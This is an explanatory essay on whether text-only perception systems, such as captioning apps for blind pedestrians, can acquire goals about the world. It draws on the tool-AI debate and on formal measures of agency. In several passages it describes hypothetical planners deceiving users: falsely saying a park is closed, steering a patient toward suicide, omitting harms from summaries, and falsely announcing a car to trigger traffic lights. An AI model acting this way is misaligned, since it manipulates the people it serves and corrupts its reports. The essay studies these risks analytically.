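# Can a perception system that only outputs text acquire goals about the world? Tool AI, agentic AI and what separates them

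## Image classifiers, captioning models and the question about them

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns probabilities over a fixed list of labels, such as "car", "bicycle" and "bus". A captioning model takes in a picture and returns a sentence describing it. Engineers build both with machine learning. They adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match many recorded examples, rather than writing rules for recognising a car. Models trained to match recorded data are called predictors. The language models behind chatbots are also predictors in their first stage of training.

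Classifiers and captioning models come up in debates about AI safety because they seem unable to do anything except return text. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes and rejects a proposal to confine AI to functions that map data to an output, such as a classification probability, and let people carry out every action. Whether the confinement would work depends partly on whether a system that only describes the world could acquire goals about it as it learned more.

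An app for blind pedestrians could monitor the street through a phone camera and say "car approaching from the left" through an earphone. Similar apps exist. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports on ScribeMe, which describes the user's surroundings through a phone or smart glasses and has thousands of users in 140 countries. Duke University's *Data+: AI-Powered Hazard Detection for the Visually Impaired* (2026) describes a team whose models give real-time audio warnings of obstacles and fast-approaching objects. The output is only words, but *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) points out that people with low vision may rely entirely on such descriptions for decisions that affect their safety.

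A single app can contain both kinds of model. *Less Redundancy* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes WalkVLM-LR, a walking assistant built at the Chinese company Tencent. Its small classifier examines the current video frame and the three before it, then assigns the scene one of three danger levels. A language model writes a reminder for the walker only when the level is high.

### From pixels to a label or a sentence

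A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, explains a common design. The program cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 pixels by 16, which gives a list of 768 numbers for each square. It multiplies each list by learned weights to get a new list, then passes the new lists through many layers of arithmetic that update each square's numbers using information from every other square. This context helps because a dark curve is hard to identify alone but is probably a wheel if it is next to a door panel and above a strip of grey.

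A classifier's last layer computes one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The best-known list of labels, from the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 entries.

A captioning model works much like an image classifier, but its labels are tokens (words and pieces of words). Given the picture and the words "car approaching from the", it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again to get the next token. A caption is in effect a series of classifications, each based on the picture and the words so far.

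### One training step

Suppose a person has labelled a photograph of a car "car". Early in training, the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.7, "bicycle" 0.2 and "bus" 0.1. The training program then computes the loss, −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label and ln is the natural logarithm. For q = 0.7, the loss is 0.36. It would have been 4.61 for q = 0.01, 0.11 for q = 0.9 and 0 for q = 1, which means complete certainty in the recorded label.

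Next the program works out whether slightly increasing each weight in the model would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. For the scores just before the softmax, the loss changes at a rate of q − 1 for the recorded label and at a rate equal to the label's own probability for each of the others. These rates are −0.3 for "car", +0.2 for "bicycle" and +0.1 for "bus", so the step pushes the score of "car" up and the other two down, "bicycle" twice as hard as "bus". Training repeats this over a very large number of pictures.

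For a caption, the program adds up the loss on each word. Say the recorded caption is "car approaching from the left" and the model gives its five words, in order, the probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5. The total loss is about 2.05. "Approaching" and "left" each add 0.69 to it, because both had probability 0.5. A mistake over "left" could be fatal for the pedestrian, while "driving" in place of "approaching" would hardly matter, but the loss does not reflect this difference. *Focus Where It Counts* criticizes standard captioning systems in general for failing to weight the elements of a scene according to what the user needs.

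The calculation uses the pixels, the recorded answer and the model's probabilities. The pixels and the answer come from the world, since somebody photographed a real street and somebody judged what was there, but the calculation uses only the stored files. If the annotator mistook a tram for a bus, the loss falls as the model learns to answer "bus". The label is a position in a list, and the arithmetic would come out the same if the engineers shuffled the list. More importantly, no term in the formula represents anything that happens after the output. The loss on the photograph of the car is 0.36 whether or not anyone hears the word "car", and regardless of what the hearer does next.

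Training adjusts a model to improve a quantity that researchers call the training objective. The term is slightly misleading, because an objective is also something a person wants. Training selects weights that give a low loss, but the claim that anything inside the model wants a low loss, or wants anything at all, needs separate evidence.

### What "narrow" describes

Early captioning models were small and specialised, which is how people tend to picture captioning models in general. According to Vo, they paired a network for images with a network for word sequences, and researchers engineered them for a single task and trained them on fairly small datasets. Anything such a model learned about streets came from captioned pictures.

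*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that is now usual. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connector converts those lists into the format of word tokens, and a large pretrained language model processes them together with the user's text. The combined system still generates only text. However, the language model has already been trained on an enormous body of writing, and *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes that the later image-and-text data, though very large, amount to a small fraction of it. Some developers now train on pictures and text together from an early stage, which Shapourian and colleagues call "native" multimodal training. This changes how the parts fit together but leaves the system just as general.

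In an extreme case, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder of about 400 million weights to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion weights and no ability to process images. They trained only the connector, which has about 50 million weights, whereas most developers also update the encoder and the language model. The resulting system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions about pictures, where random guessing would give 12.2%. It scored 42.3% on the same questions with the pictures removed, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing did not depend on seeing them.

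If that system were put in a phone app that only described streets, it would look like a narrow tool, but only its use would be narrow. The model would still contain whatever GLM-5.2 had absorbed about law, chemistry and human behaviour. WalkVLM-LR is a more modest example, since Li and colleagues started from a general vision-language model with 2 billion weights. The EU's AI Act also defines a general-purpose model by what it can competently do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields adds that the European Commission's guidelines exclude models limited to tasks like speech transcription, and treat the ability to generate language as a strong indicator of generality.

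Some perception models are still entirely narrow. *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* (Harvard SEAS, 2026) presents Mobilio, whose vision model marks sidewalks, crosswalks and roads in the camera image. The engineer Raymond Liu trained it on pictures taken from a pedestrian's position because models trained on images from car-mounted cameras often misclassified what a pedestrian needs to find. Even if an argument that such a model has no wants is sound, it may not apply to GLM-5.2 with a camera attached.

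### Where the training signal comes from

The training step above is supervised learning, in which each example comes with a recorded answer and training moves the model's output towards it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, a rule gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Shapourian and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the last of four usual stages for vision-language models, although they left it out of their own. When developers include it, the stage can be very small. The pipeline in *LoopVL* (2026) has 16.81 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by 6 million tokens of reinforcement learning, about one for every 2,800. A small stage can still change how a model behaves. Lee and colleagues found that their supervised stage suppressed the language model's tendency to reason before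 answering, and that reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems, each presented as an image, restored it.

Reinforcement learning is also the method behind game-playing programs and many robots, but using it to train a system that describes streets may not make that system pursue outcomes. Li and colleagues used it for their walking assistant because they found existing vision-language models too wordy for walkers, even after fine-tuning. To get shorter reminders, they defined four rewards, for conciseness, fluency, keywords and accuracy. The conciseness reward is a fixed maximum minus ((L − L₀)/L₀)², where L is the length of the reminder and L₀ the ideal length. If the ideal is 10 words, a reminder of 15 words loses 0.25 and one of 20 words loses 1. The accuracy reward measures how closely the text resembles a human annotation, and the keyword reward counts synonyms of the annotation's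 key terms. The fluency reward depends on how probable and how unrepetitive the wording is. The training program can compute all four without a walker, so the reward does not depend on whether a person who hears the reminder avoids an obstacle.

Mobilio, by contrast, has a component that guides its user with beeps, measures how accurately they follow the beeps as they walk, and adjusts the sounds accordingly. The effect of its output on a person therefore feeds back into later outputs. The component adjusts only cues and pitch patterns, so it isn't a cause for concern. But the four rewards lack this feedback, which probably matters more for the question of goals than whether the engineers describe their method as reinforcement learning.

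It also matters whether training continues after release. Many deployed models have frozen weights, so use does not alter them. Others are trained further on data from their use. Be My Eyes (2026), a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video, announced that it would supply video from its platform to Meta for training AI models, with an opt-out for users. It withheld its own AI assistant's responses. If a developer retrained a street app on its users' footage, the footage would show streets as people had walked them under the app's guidance, so the old model's outputs could affect the new model's weights.

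### Three questions

The worry about perception systems runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Could the system come to prefer some states of the world to others?
2. Could its text bring such states about?
3. Could people turn it into an agent, a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have?

A model without preferences can still send a pedestrian into traffic by mistake. Even if a model has no preferences and makes no dangerous mistakes, a programmer may need only an afternoon to give it control of something.

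Learning facts is different from acquiring preferences. More training data might teach the street app that electric cars are quiet, that headlights reflected in a shop window mean a vehicle behind the parked van, or that walkers stop when they hear "car". The last of these facts is about the effect of the app's own words, but even it doesn't rank a walker who stops above one who goes on. Two models could hold exactly the same facts, face the same empty road and still give different outputs. One outputs the sentence that best fits the picture, "road clear". The other prefers that the walker stand still, so it outputs "car approaching from the left". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what having a goal amounts to, but a world-directed goal in the sense used here would be something like the second model's preference, which is about states of affairs beyond the output and shapes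 the output.

The two models would be hard to tell apart on a busy road, because the accurate sentence there is also the one that stops the walker. The distinction shows that evidence of growing knowledge is not yet evidence of a goal. It does not prove that learning facts can never lead a model to want things, which is the main point in dispute. A captioning model trained from scratch on street photographs has little chance to learn how people react to warnings, but the text used to train a language model is full of examples. If a newer system built on a pretrained language model did develop a preference, it would already have the knowledge needed to act on it.

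A system's text output can affect the world whether or not the system has goals. For example, a synthetic voice saying "Car approaching from the left" can stop a person in mid-stride. How much influence the output has depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

Developers have already taken a step toward turning the system into an agent, with very little alteration. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) took a vision-language model with 3 billion weights that produces only text and, without changing its architecture, trained it further to write robot movements as strings of whole numbers. They used the same kind of loss as in the training step above. A robot arm carried out the movements, pushing an apple and picking up a banana. The result may not be an agent, because the model learned by matching recorded demonstrations and nothing in its training scored what happened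 to the objects. But its output is still text, and that text moves objects without a person in between.

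## How tools, oracles and agents were told apart

In VLA-0, a robot arm moves according to the numbers that the model writes. If a technician instead read those numbers on a screen and decided whether to run the arm, many people would call the system a tool. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made roughly this distinction in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that worked on making future AI safe. His argument, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as people can. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the debate, credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

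### Two programs that differ in their last step

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first instruction, which is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes that action. The tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, its probable intermediate outcomes and which other actions would also give high values of P.

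Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. If three routes to a pharmacy take 9, 11 and 14 minutes, a tool shows the 9-minute route with the others beneath it. An agent with the same scores, installed in a powered wheelchair, starts driving the user along the 9-minute route. Karnofsky argued that neither calculating nor displaying is an instruction to maximise anything. In his view, a tool is therefore not the kind of thing that can want something, and people need not suspect it of displaying misleading results on purpose. The tool might still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first by mistake.

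Karnofsky had worked out a more detailed version the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Their correspondence, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), includes a short program for a "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the request. It then goes through a fixed list of all possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data. Its last line reports the action whose outcome scores highest. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would need to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't.

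The data are fixed because some critics had objected that a program needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool works with the data it has and, if more would help, can display a suggestion to collect it. A street app whose view is blocked could output "point the phone further left" and leave the user to move it.

This argument assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it, and so can choose whether the software displays the result or acts on it. Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software met this condition. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its top candidate answers with their scores. For AGI, he relied on an intuition that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any of them, though he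 was "not highly confident" about this. He allowed for exceptions, such as a black-box emulation of a human mind. He also expected AGI to work as a tool by default, though developers now sell many of their strongest models as agents.

The premise fits programs that people wrote line by line, where a programmer can replace the instruction that displays a route with another. Nobody wrote the steps inside a trained network. A programmer can still stop the network's output from controlling a wheelchair, but that does not guarantee that the calculation before the output is a neutral scoring of options.

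Tallinn pointed out that anyone could rejoin these steps by attaching a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for an action and then carries it out. His example was a program that requests the packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding a master program would probably be easy. He also called the Google Maps AGI "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He claimed only that the danger would come from people's aims, and that the program would add no aims of its own.

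### Why Karnofsky denied that a tool is a boxed oracle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later sorted advanced AI into four types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The table draws on two sets of notes and discussion from an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014) and *Superintelligence 16* (2014). The last column applies the types to the case of a blind pedestrian.

| Type | What defines it | Example |
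|---|---|---|
| Oracle | It only answers questions | It answers "Is anything coming from the left?" |
| Genie | It carries out a command, then waits for another | It drives a wheelchair to the pharmacy and stops |
| Sovereign | It acts autonomously, possibly for long-range objectives | It runs the wheelchair and the traffic lights for years to keep the user safe |
| Tool | Its designers did not intend goal-directed behaviour | It reads out three routes and their walking times |

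The types overlap because they rest on different properties. Oracles are defined by the form of their output, and tools by the absence of goals behind it. *Superintelligence 15* says that an oracle could be either a tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. It therefore proposes separate scales for how goal-directed a system is and how much say people have in what it does. A program that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular books might be low on both.

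One participant in *Superintelligence 16* took a tool to be something that always waits and does nothing by default. The street app, which watches the camera feed and speaks up unasked, is not a tool by that definition, even if it has no goals. The website Keep The Future Human uses "Tool" more broadly, for systems over which people have guaranteed control, including general and powerful ones.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from two kinds of oracle. The first has a utility function that may conflict with human interests, so people confine it and hope to control it by force. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* takes this view, treating oracle AI as the problem of "boxing" a potentially unfriendly superintelligence. With the second kind, designers succeed in building a utility function that makes the AI want to answer helpfully. Both kinds of oracle have a motive, but Karnofsky's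 tool has none, so it doesn't need to be confined or made benevolent.

Karnofsky's opponents doubted that a system could be so capable and still have no motive. Karnofsky himself had called the Google Maps AGI "a form of Oracle" in 2011, and Tallinn suspected that it had to be either a narrow AI or an "oracle in disguise". A narrow AI would be safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle in disguise would seem safe because they had pictured it only in narrow uses.

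A participant in *Superintelligence 16* summarised a related worry of Bostrom's, that a strong enough search for solutions is more or less a goal. Another participant replied that he could pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, and predict exactly what it would do next. He saw a danger only in searches that people cannot inspect this way, such as those using neural networks.

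### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "Just make suggestions" sounds safe because it is an English phrase, and that the difficulties appear when someone tries to write the program.

Yudkowsky began with the instruction to go through all possible actions, which no real planner can follow. A walk with 20 junctions and three ways onward at each has about 3.5 billion possible routes. He would start a route planner with a standard method called A* search, which always extends the partial route with the lowest score f = g + h, where g is the travel time so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. If h never overestimates, A* finds the fastest route. When that takes too long, programmers can use f = g + w·h, with w greater than 1. This version usually finishes sooner, but its route may take up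 to w times as long as the fastest one. If w is 1.5 and the fastest route takes 10 minutes, the user might get any route of up to 15 minutes, and the details of the algorithm determine which.

Open-ended problems such as curing a disease are much harder. In Yudkowsky's view, the planner at best finds a good answer that depends on both the utility function and which answers its search can easily produce. Choosing P alone therefore does not determine what the planner will propose. This makes its proposals harder to predict, but does not by itself give the planner a motive to mislead anyone.

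The "report" instruction comes closer to doing that. Suppose Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Or suppose a planner predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A person can follow only a small part of the reasoning, so something has to select that part. If the designers require plans that the user understands, the program may have to model the user, predict what they would believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation accordingly. The explanation is then an action the program selects for its effect on a person.

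Terrible answers can score well on the criterion for that selection. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that there is no way, that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that this answer will lead the patient to commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast of death come true.

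If the planner's score instead depends on how good the outcome is for the user, regardless of whether the report is accurate, a useful false report can score higher than a true one. If the score depends on the user's happiness, the planner may raise its score by persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not think any particular failure was certain, but he offered to show how any attempted specification would go wrong once its designer had made it precise enough.

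### What a summary leaves out

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, focused on the summary a tool gives of its plans. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might list two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases, and people would choose the second. In practice, the plans would look more like "run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician", and nobody could judge them without relying on the tool's summary of where they led.

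Armstrong concluded that the standard for a good summary takes over the role of the agent's utility function. If the standard is that people will later agree with the summary, the tool could satisfy it with a plan that rewires their minds until they agree. If the designers write an objective standard and forget something, such as human autonomy, the summaries will not protect it and the search can return plans that sacrifice it. The designers also cannot simply ask people which summary is best, because they would not know what the summarised plans would do. The designers could train the system on toy problems and spot-check the results, but Armstrong considered this a weak safeguard.

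Yudkowsky gave a smaller example in the comments under his reply. Two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. If nothing in the program marks music as valuable, its description of the plans may leave out the loss. It could not list every effect instead, because any action has far too many.

### Plans judged as carried out, and messages judged as read

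One participant in the discussion objected that Yudkowsky was still describing an agent. Ordinary decision support, such as a route finder or a program that suggests a diagnosis from medical data, runs an algorithm on its inputs and shows the result. It does not choose among explanations according to what they will make the user do. Another participant gave the example of image classification, where the "computation doesn’t involve the human." Karnofsky proposed a program that would compute a plan, print it and answer questions about its effects. Fixed algorithms with no utility function would do the printing and answering, and the program would contain no procedure for carrying out the plan.

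Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the prediction function, which a commenter pointed out in the thread on Karnofsky's objection. The function could predict what happens if people carry out a plan, or what happens if the program outputs it. Suppose that a walker can take a lane, which takes 10 minutes, or a park path, which takes 20. A planner that compares the routes by how long they take when followed recommends the lane. But the walker dislikes the lane and, given honest advice, takes it only half the time, so the average walk lasts 15 minutes. If the planner falsely says that the park is closed, the walker always takes the lane and the average falls to 10. A planner that chooses the message that leads to the shortest average walk will therefore lie about the park.

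Both planners only output words, and the user does the walking. But the planner that lies fits Karnofsky's description of an agent, because it calculates which message would maximise P and then sends that message as its action. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* drew the same boundary, saying that once P depends on how the operators respond to a plan, the consequences of showing them the plan begin to matter. He added that leaving out their response makes a good plan harder to define, because the natural way to judge a plan is by its expected consequences.

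A tool can become an agent without any change to its interface. A participant in *Superintelligence 16* imagined a future Google Maps that prevents traffic jams by recommending different routes to different drivers, and learns from where their phones go. Each driver would still see a suggested route and could ignore it, but the service would be choosing its suggestions for their effect on traffic across the city.

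The objection that Yudkowsky had described an agent seems right about the cheap cure. A planner that judges each plan by what would happen if it were carried out, and prints it by a fixed rule, has no reason to prefer the fatal report. Armstrong's problem remains, because a fixed summary also leaves things out. Karnofsky's procedure, in which people examine the printed plan and keep adjusting the program until the plan appears safe, could make this worse. If the summary consistently omits a certain kind of fault, these adjustments will tend to favour plans with faults of that kind, even though nothing in the program aims to deceive.

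Yudkowsky also doubted that fixed printing would work for a powerful planner, because explaining something in human language may require reasoning about what the listener will understand. He granted that a planner with thoughts people could read directly was "not unthinkable", but he expected it to be hard to build. He pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he said that finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder than finding out why Google Maps chose a road. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for that purpose. Neither produced evidence about these interfaces, and the exchange ended without agreement.

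### The captioning app

A captioning app fits neither of Karnofsky's descriptions exactly, because it ranks captions rather than calculating which action would maximise something. Nobody gave it a list of actions, a function that predicts where each action leads or a parameter for scoring the results. In the Google Maps AGI, a captioning model would at most supply some of the data, for example that a van is blocking the pavement.

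The separability premise holds at the model's output. The model computes its word probabilities before the phone speaks, so a programmer could display the three most likely captions, as Karnofsky suggested for Watson's answers, or use the top one to control a wheelchair's brakes. The probabilities are therefore separable from their use, but the network might still do something like planning while computing them.

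His other condition, that nothing selects the report for its effect, also holds for a model trained only on recorded captions, at least in its training objective, which has no term for the listener's reaction. The cheap cure therefore has no direct counterpart here. The app would fail in that way only if it predicted what the walker would do after each possible sentence and chose the sentence with the best result. If an ordinary captioning model says "car approaching" on an empty road, it has more likely mistaken a shadow for a car. Developers could weaken this protection by training the model on walkers' reactions, because its score would then depend on how people respond to what it says.

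Yudkowsky's point about search does not apply to a classifier with a short list of labels. The danger classifier in WalkVLM-LR, for example, can compute a probability for each of its three levels. The point does apply to a captioning model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token captions, and the program examines a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends partly on how it picks each word. But the program compares these candidates as descriptions, so a poor search gives the walker a clumsy or false sentence, whereas a planner searches through courses of action and may find one that nobody thought to rule out.

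A system that answers requests for plans does more than perceive. The model in Mobilio that marks sidewalks and crosswalks cannot answer "Should I cross now?", but an app built on a general language model can, and a walker may follow its recommendation. The walker cannot tell from the answer alone whether the language model compared outcomes or only imitated how people answer such questions.

Armstrong's worry about omissions applies even to a system that only describes what it sees. Thousands of true sentences could describe a street scene, and the walker hears one. "Car approaching from the left" may leave out a cyclist behind the car. What the app mentions depends on what annotators thought worth recording and, in WalkVLM-LR, on the reward for conciseness, which can count against adding "and a cyclist behind it". Blind users also can't easily notice what is missing. Still, how often a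 captioning model omits something important depends on what happens to be in the street, whereas a planner's search may steer towards plans whose harms the summary leaves out.

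## What counts as having a goal, and a goal about the world

Karnofsky held that a tool has no motive, and his critics doubted that a very capable system could lack one. Neither side offered a test for whether a given program has a motive. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what a goal is, some with formulas. Under all of these accounts, people have goals and stones do not, but the accounts differ on thermostats, chess engines and image classifiers.

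### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people use physics to predict where a falling stone will land, but predict a chess player's moves by working out what a rational player with the same beliefs and desires would do. He called the second method the intentional stance, and it works on chess computers too. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts what it does.

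On this view, goals need not exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two accounts of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's own position has something of both. University course notes titled *The intentional stance* explain it with a story about Martians who can calculate every human movement from physics and never think of anybody as wanting anything. They would still miss something objective, the patterns that show up only in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, a walker who wants to reach the pharmacy might turn left, wait at a crossing or phone for a taxi, movements that have little in common physically but serve the same goal.

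*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* holds that describing a system as having a goal adds something only when the goal unites cases that no single physical explanation does. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the goal of getting food does. With a thermostat set to 65 degrees, "it wants the room at 65" covers the same cases as "the switch closes below 65", so the goal adds nothing.

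The intentional stance works to some extent on a captioning model, since we can predict the street app fairly well by treating it as a speaker who wants to describe the street correctly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the objection that the outputs of such systems merely fit their inputs statistically, relative to a loss function, which leaves no room for real agency. It replies that if people need to ascribe agency to a system in order to explain it, that is at least good evidence of agency. The objection seems hasty, since it concerns how training found the weights and not what the weights compute. But the reply gives little reason to think that a captioning model has goals about streets. To predict the app, we only need to assume that it has the goal of describing the street accurately, which is a goal about its own output.

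### What selection favoured and what the system pursues

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a system's own goals from the objective that designers or evolution selected it for. Insects evolved instincts that sustain complex colonies, but an ant can play its part without understanding the colony. Similarly, Ngo says, image classifiers can achieve a low loss without representing it, or anything else, as something to aim for. A system might also have a goal that it wasn't selected for.

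Ngo judges whether a system has its own goals by six abilities, each a matter of degree. Such a system understands that its behaviour affects the world, considers many possible plans, chooses among them by their outcomes, takes account of distant effects, acts as a unified whole, and revises its plans when circumstances change. A classifier has none of these abilities. A chess engine considers plans and compares their outcomes, but only within the game.

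This account depends on what happens inside the system, not only on its behaviour, as the intentional stance does. That makes it harder to apply, because nobody can read such abilities directly from a network's weights. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also note in *Discovering Agents* that each ability leaves room for interpretation.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compared two descriptions of a system. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent acts, more or less competently, to achieve some goal. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

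P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over possible rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted one of the balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the last move and whatever was in front of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did, which gives a probability of 0.999 that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. One that followed the walls was classified as a device. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicts its path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

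A thermostat is near the borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. A clear case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Listing the network's weights would take a very long time, but its goal, winning at Go, can be stated in a few words. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so a system can count as an agent by this standard without planning.

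An image classifier also has a very long list of weights, and "it gives the correct label" is also a short description. Whether the classifier counts as an agent therefore depends on which goals the observer includes. The device description should be the better one if those goals all concern streets and walkers, but the agent description might be better if they include correct labelling.

Kenton and colleagues raise a different problem, that the calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so the method may mistake it for an agent.

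### Changing what the outputs do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. The definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

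Their main example is a mouse in the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse with enough trials to learn from will go left.

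A further experiment distinguishes what the mouse values from what it pursues only as a means. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it still turns the machine up whenever the temperature drops, and the room gets even colder, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, by their definition, a network trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are frozen, but the process that trained it is.

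### The street app and the traffic lights

The same test works on the app for blind pedestrians. Suppose engineers connect it to a crossing so that whenever it says "car", the traffic stops, the walker's light turns green and a beeper signals that it is safe to cross. Then they retrain the app.

Retraining on the same photographs and recorded captions makes the same adjustments to the weights, because the loss still depends only on those stored files. The retrained model therefore outputs "car" wherever the old one did.

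Now suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the walker gets across within a minute. At a red light on an empty road, "road clear" might earn the reward 30% of the time, because many walkers wait for the beeper anyway. "Car" might earn it 5% of the time before the engineers make the connection and 95% afterwards. Training could then make the app say "car" when there is none, if the app tried the word on empty roads often enough for the reward to have an effect.

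How a system is trained matters less than what its score depends on. The four rewards used for WalkVLM-LR can all be calculated from the text and the annotation, so connecting the word "car" to the lights would not affect them. Mobilio's guidance component adjusts its beeps to how accurately people follow them. It would adapt if walkers began to react differently, so by this test it has a very small goal about the world.

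The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues stress. If someone swapped "car" and "bus" in the stored labels, a retrained classifier would swap its answers. The classifier together with its training therefore adapts to how its answers are scored. An investigator who included only the answers and the score would find an agent pursuing a good score. Adding the traffic lights would show that the answers do not respond to them.

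Removing people from the training loop may not prevent such adaptation. Some researchers had proposed that recommendation systems maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that the systems would have no incentive to change what users think. Kenton and colleagues reply that if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and through it the recommendations. A street app that learned from predicted walker satisfaction would have the same problem if the predictions came from earlier walkers' reactions.

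When a system is built on a language model, a tester can run a version of the test without retraining it, by describing the new connection in the prompt. If the app then says "car" on an empty road, it has adapted without any change to its weights.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For one decision among n options,

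MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

Here s is the situation, d is the decision the system makes, and E is the average over situations and decisions. The predictor π_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how well that option is expected to serve the goal and β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes more likely. Taking the maximum over β means that a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. If the system makes several decisions, their terms are added together.

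Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two options gives ln ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. The score is always 0 for a goal that the system cannot affect.

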